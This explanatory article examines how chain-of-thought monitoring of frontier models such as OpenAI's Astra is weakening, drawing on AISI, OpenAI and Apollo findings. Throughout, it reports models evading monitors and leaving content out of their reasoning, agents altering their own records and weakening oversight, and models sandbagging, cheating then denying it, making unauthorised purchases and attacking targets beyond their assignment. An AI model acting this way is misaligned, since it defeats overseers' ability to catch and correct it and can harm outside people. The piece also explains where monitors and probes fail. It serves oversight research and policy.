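A less revealing chain of thought can also make a model look better behaved. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and Sol each write the next turn, and ran a monitor on the results. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but it says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought. If the monitor was 47% as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often.

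Other tests suggest the improvement is at least partly real, because they measured what the models did. In simulated workplaces, where the models used email, browsers and other software, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

### The AI Security Institute's trend report

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published a report by Taylor and colleagues on how the monitorability of frontier models is changing. In a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute attributes the findings to its own pre-deployment testing and presents them alongside what others have reported. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives many of the figures.

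AISI found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. This is somewhat higher than AISI's estimate when Astra launched. For models AISI had tested earlier, the figure was six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and its report gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

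In evasion tests, both OpenAI and AISI found that their newest models could get past some monitors more often than earlier models could.

Some models also seem to notice when someone is checking on them. In one pre-release evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being tested, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less. This is a problem for any calculation like the one above, because a model might show 95% of its conflicts when it doesn't suspect a monitor but far fewer when it does.

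According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Those agents' reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. An agent can apparently interfere with its overseers and still write down what it is doing.

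AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. Monitors that rely on records of actions or on written reasoning may reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future.

AISI had warned of this in May. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, started from 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. Jordan Taylor, in a personal comment on the report, described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible". He thought people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad, for example by reading its reasoning or because the AI admitted it. But he suspected that overseers were playing on "easy-mode" compared with what was coming.

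### Actions

A monitor that also reads a model's actions doesn't have to rely on the model's account of them. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions would raise an alarm without any chain of thought. If an agent deletes the log of its own mistakes, the command is in the record of its actions, whatever reason the agent gives.

Actions are much weaker evidence of why the model did something. An agent that does badly on a test may be sandbagging or may be unable to do better, and its answers could look the same either way. OpenAI gives this as a case where the chain of thought could help. A monitor looking for conflict has the same difficulty, since the record of actions leaves out any action the model nearly took.

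Reading a model's actions also keeps a monitor from being falsely reassured by its careful reasoning. AISI put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it could attack targets outside its assignment. In a sample of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to such attacks, Astra considered the limits of its assignment every time but still often went beyond them. Its reasoning might reflect a real conflict between finishing the task and staying within those limits, but a monitor that assumed Astra would act on its concern would often have been wrong.

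### Repeated samples

A monitor can make up for a text that reveals little by running the model again. Suppose each conflict in the illustration has a 25% chance of showing in any one run. If ten independent runs of the same prompt all produce clean texts, the probability of conflict falls from 10% to about 0.7%, almost as low as after one clean text from the more revealing model.

But the 25% could also mean that a quarter of conflicts always show and the rest never do. Then ten clean runs leave the probability at about 8.4%, slightly higher than after one, because the extra runs can't rule out any more conflicts but do rule out some harmless cases in which a sign appears by chance. Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest that both patterns occur, since some hints surfaced after enough samples and others hardly ever did.

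If rerunning the same prompt doesn't help, a monitor can change the prompt between runs, as in an intervention test. For example, comparing runs with and without a brochure in the prompt would reveal the brochure's influence on the answers, even if it was never mentioned in the text.

Repeating a run is harder for an agent because its earlier actions have changed the files and services it was using. OpenAI worked around this in its replay of coding tasks by restoring each workspace and having a language model simulate the tools' responses. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. An overseer who has the model and enough of the original environment can therefore learn more than a customer who has only the log.

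### Questions put to the model

A monitor can also ask the model what it was doing. The answer is more text from the same model, so it has many of the weaknesses of the text it wrote before. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when AISI tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

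An honest answer may not be enough either. In July 2026, during another AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

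This might be a conflict between what the model knows and what it is inclined to do, or the question might prompt thoughts that never come up while the model works on its task. Either way, a monitor that relied on the model's answer would expect the model to refrain. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model states in its reasoning that none of it is real.

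Questioning a model is most useful when someone can check its answers. If a model admits to cheating, the overseer knows where to look in the code. A denial is much less useful, especially from a model known to make false denials. Training models to write honest confessions may help, but graders can't easily check a confession about an internal conflict.

### Activations

A probe could catch conflicts that the text doesn't show. Suppose a probe detects 80% of conflicts and also fires in 5% of cases without one. Among the clean texts in the illustration, it would flag 60 of the 75 with conflicts, along with about 45 texts without a conflict. If the probe fired on a clean text, the probability of conflict would therefore rise from 7.8% to about 57%. If it didn't fire, the probability would fall to about 1.7%.

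These figures assume that the probe works as well on conflicts hidden from the text as on conflicts in general. That may be optimistic if researchers trained it on examples they found by reading, since those conflicts show in the text. The earlier comparisons of activations with text also showed that a probe has to target the right thing.

Companies still seem to rely mainly on text for routine monitoring. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the prompt, the chain of thought, the tool calls and the outputs. In its November study, OpenAI wrote that monitoring could use actions or activations but that it had so far also relied on chains of thought.

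Activations have already helped researchers investigate particular models. According to Taylor, when researchers build a model with a hidden goal that it is aware of, they can usually find the goal, for example by examining the model's internals. In AISI's work on sandbagging, a monitor that read only text did worse as tasks got harder, while probes for deception did well on the same tasks. But the probes did worse in later experiments with larger models and harder tasks. So researchers can't assume that activations will stay reliable when the text becomes less so.

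### The argument over Astra

These technical questions became a public dispute when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) collects the first reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the few red lines in the AI industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless".

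After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. Wildeford argued that a company that gives up some of that record may not be able to explain the next incident. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety non-profit Nightingale, told Axios in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that the lack of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

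Several critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow it. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Greenblatt was concerned that OpenAI itself could later increase the number of loops.

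Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and they criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. He thought monitoring could still get harder for other reasons. According to Axios, OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that the company didn't intend this.

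The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. OpenAI's own tests show that monitorability fell substantially, whatever the cause. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that some of the people now arguing about Astra, including Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that warned of such a fall.

They disagree more about whether OpenAI should have released the model anyway. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional layer, so it accepted a less monitorable model that behaved better. That trade-off is reasonable if the evidence of better behaviour is sound, but some of that evidence came from reading Astra's reasoning, which had become less revealing. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of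 samples at one high-effort setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo didn't consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The workplace tests are better evidence because they don't depend on what Astra wrote, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

Others think the chain of thought was always too fragile to rely on. Barez and colleagues, and Šekrst, doubt that it explains a model's computation. If they are right, OpenAI has lost less than its critics think. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it a "fragile" window into a model's reasoning but also sees a significant opportunity there. Live Science's *AI could soon think in ways we don't even understand* points out that Korbak and colleagues suggest using other models to read chains of thought but don't specify how to keep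 those models from becoming misaligned too.

The Hugging Face investigation is a good reason to keep reading chains of thought, which can be fragile and still be the best record available. But the investigators already knew that an attack had happened and were looking for it. Concluding from the same kind of text that nothing is wrong requires much more trust in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra says that the results underscore the need for ways to audit models' alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

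### Disclosure and accountability

Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, and said it would need careful technical specifications and political will. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about possible standards. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models' alignment carries over to new situations.

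A standard could ask companies to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a developer that rejects a change to its algorithms because it would improve capability slightly but make the chain of thought much harder to read. The Forum treats readability as one consideration among many, and says that supervising a model's reasoning steps directly might be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less reliable for monitoring.

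*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, recommends that policymakers ensure models' reasoning remains readable, standardise outside evaluators' access to models, and strengthen safeguards after release. Readability alone would not be enough. Astra's description of sunlight on a desk was readable but contained nothing about how the model found its answer.

Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make their models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. They point to a series of incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to outside systems or otherwise acted without authorisation. If an agent's record contains only innocuous reasoning and a harmful action, investigators may be able to establish what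 the agent did but not whether it made a mistake, misread its instructions or knowingly ignored them. It could then be hard for the company to know what to fix, and for anyone harmed to show that the company should have foreseen the harm.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers in 2025 to evaluate how monitorable their models are and to report the results. In the European Union, as Constantin explains, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to file these results with the AI Office, which oversees such models for the European Commission. Filing the results doesn't make them public, so customers and outside researchers might not see them.

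If such a filing gave only a single combined score, the AI Office couldn't work out how strongly a clean text from the model counts as evidence against misbehaviour. It would need separate true positive and true negative rates for each kind of misbehaviour, measured at the reasoning lengths customers use. It would also need to know how often the chain of thought is empty, and whether the rates change when the model thinks someone is reading.
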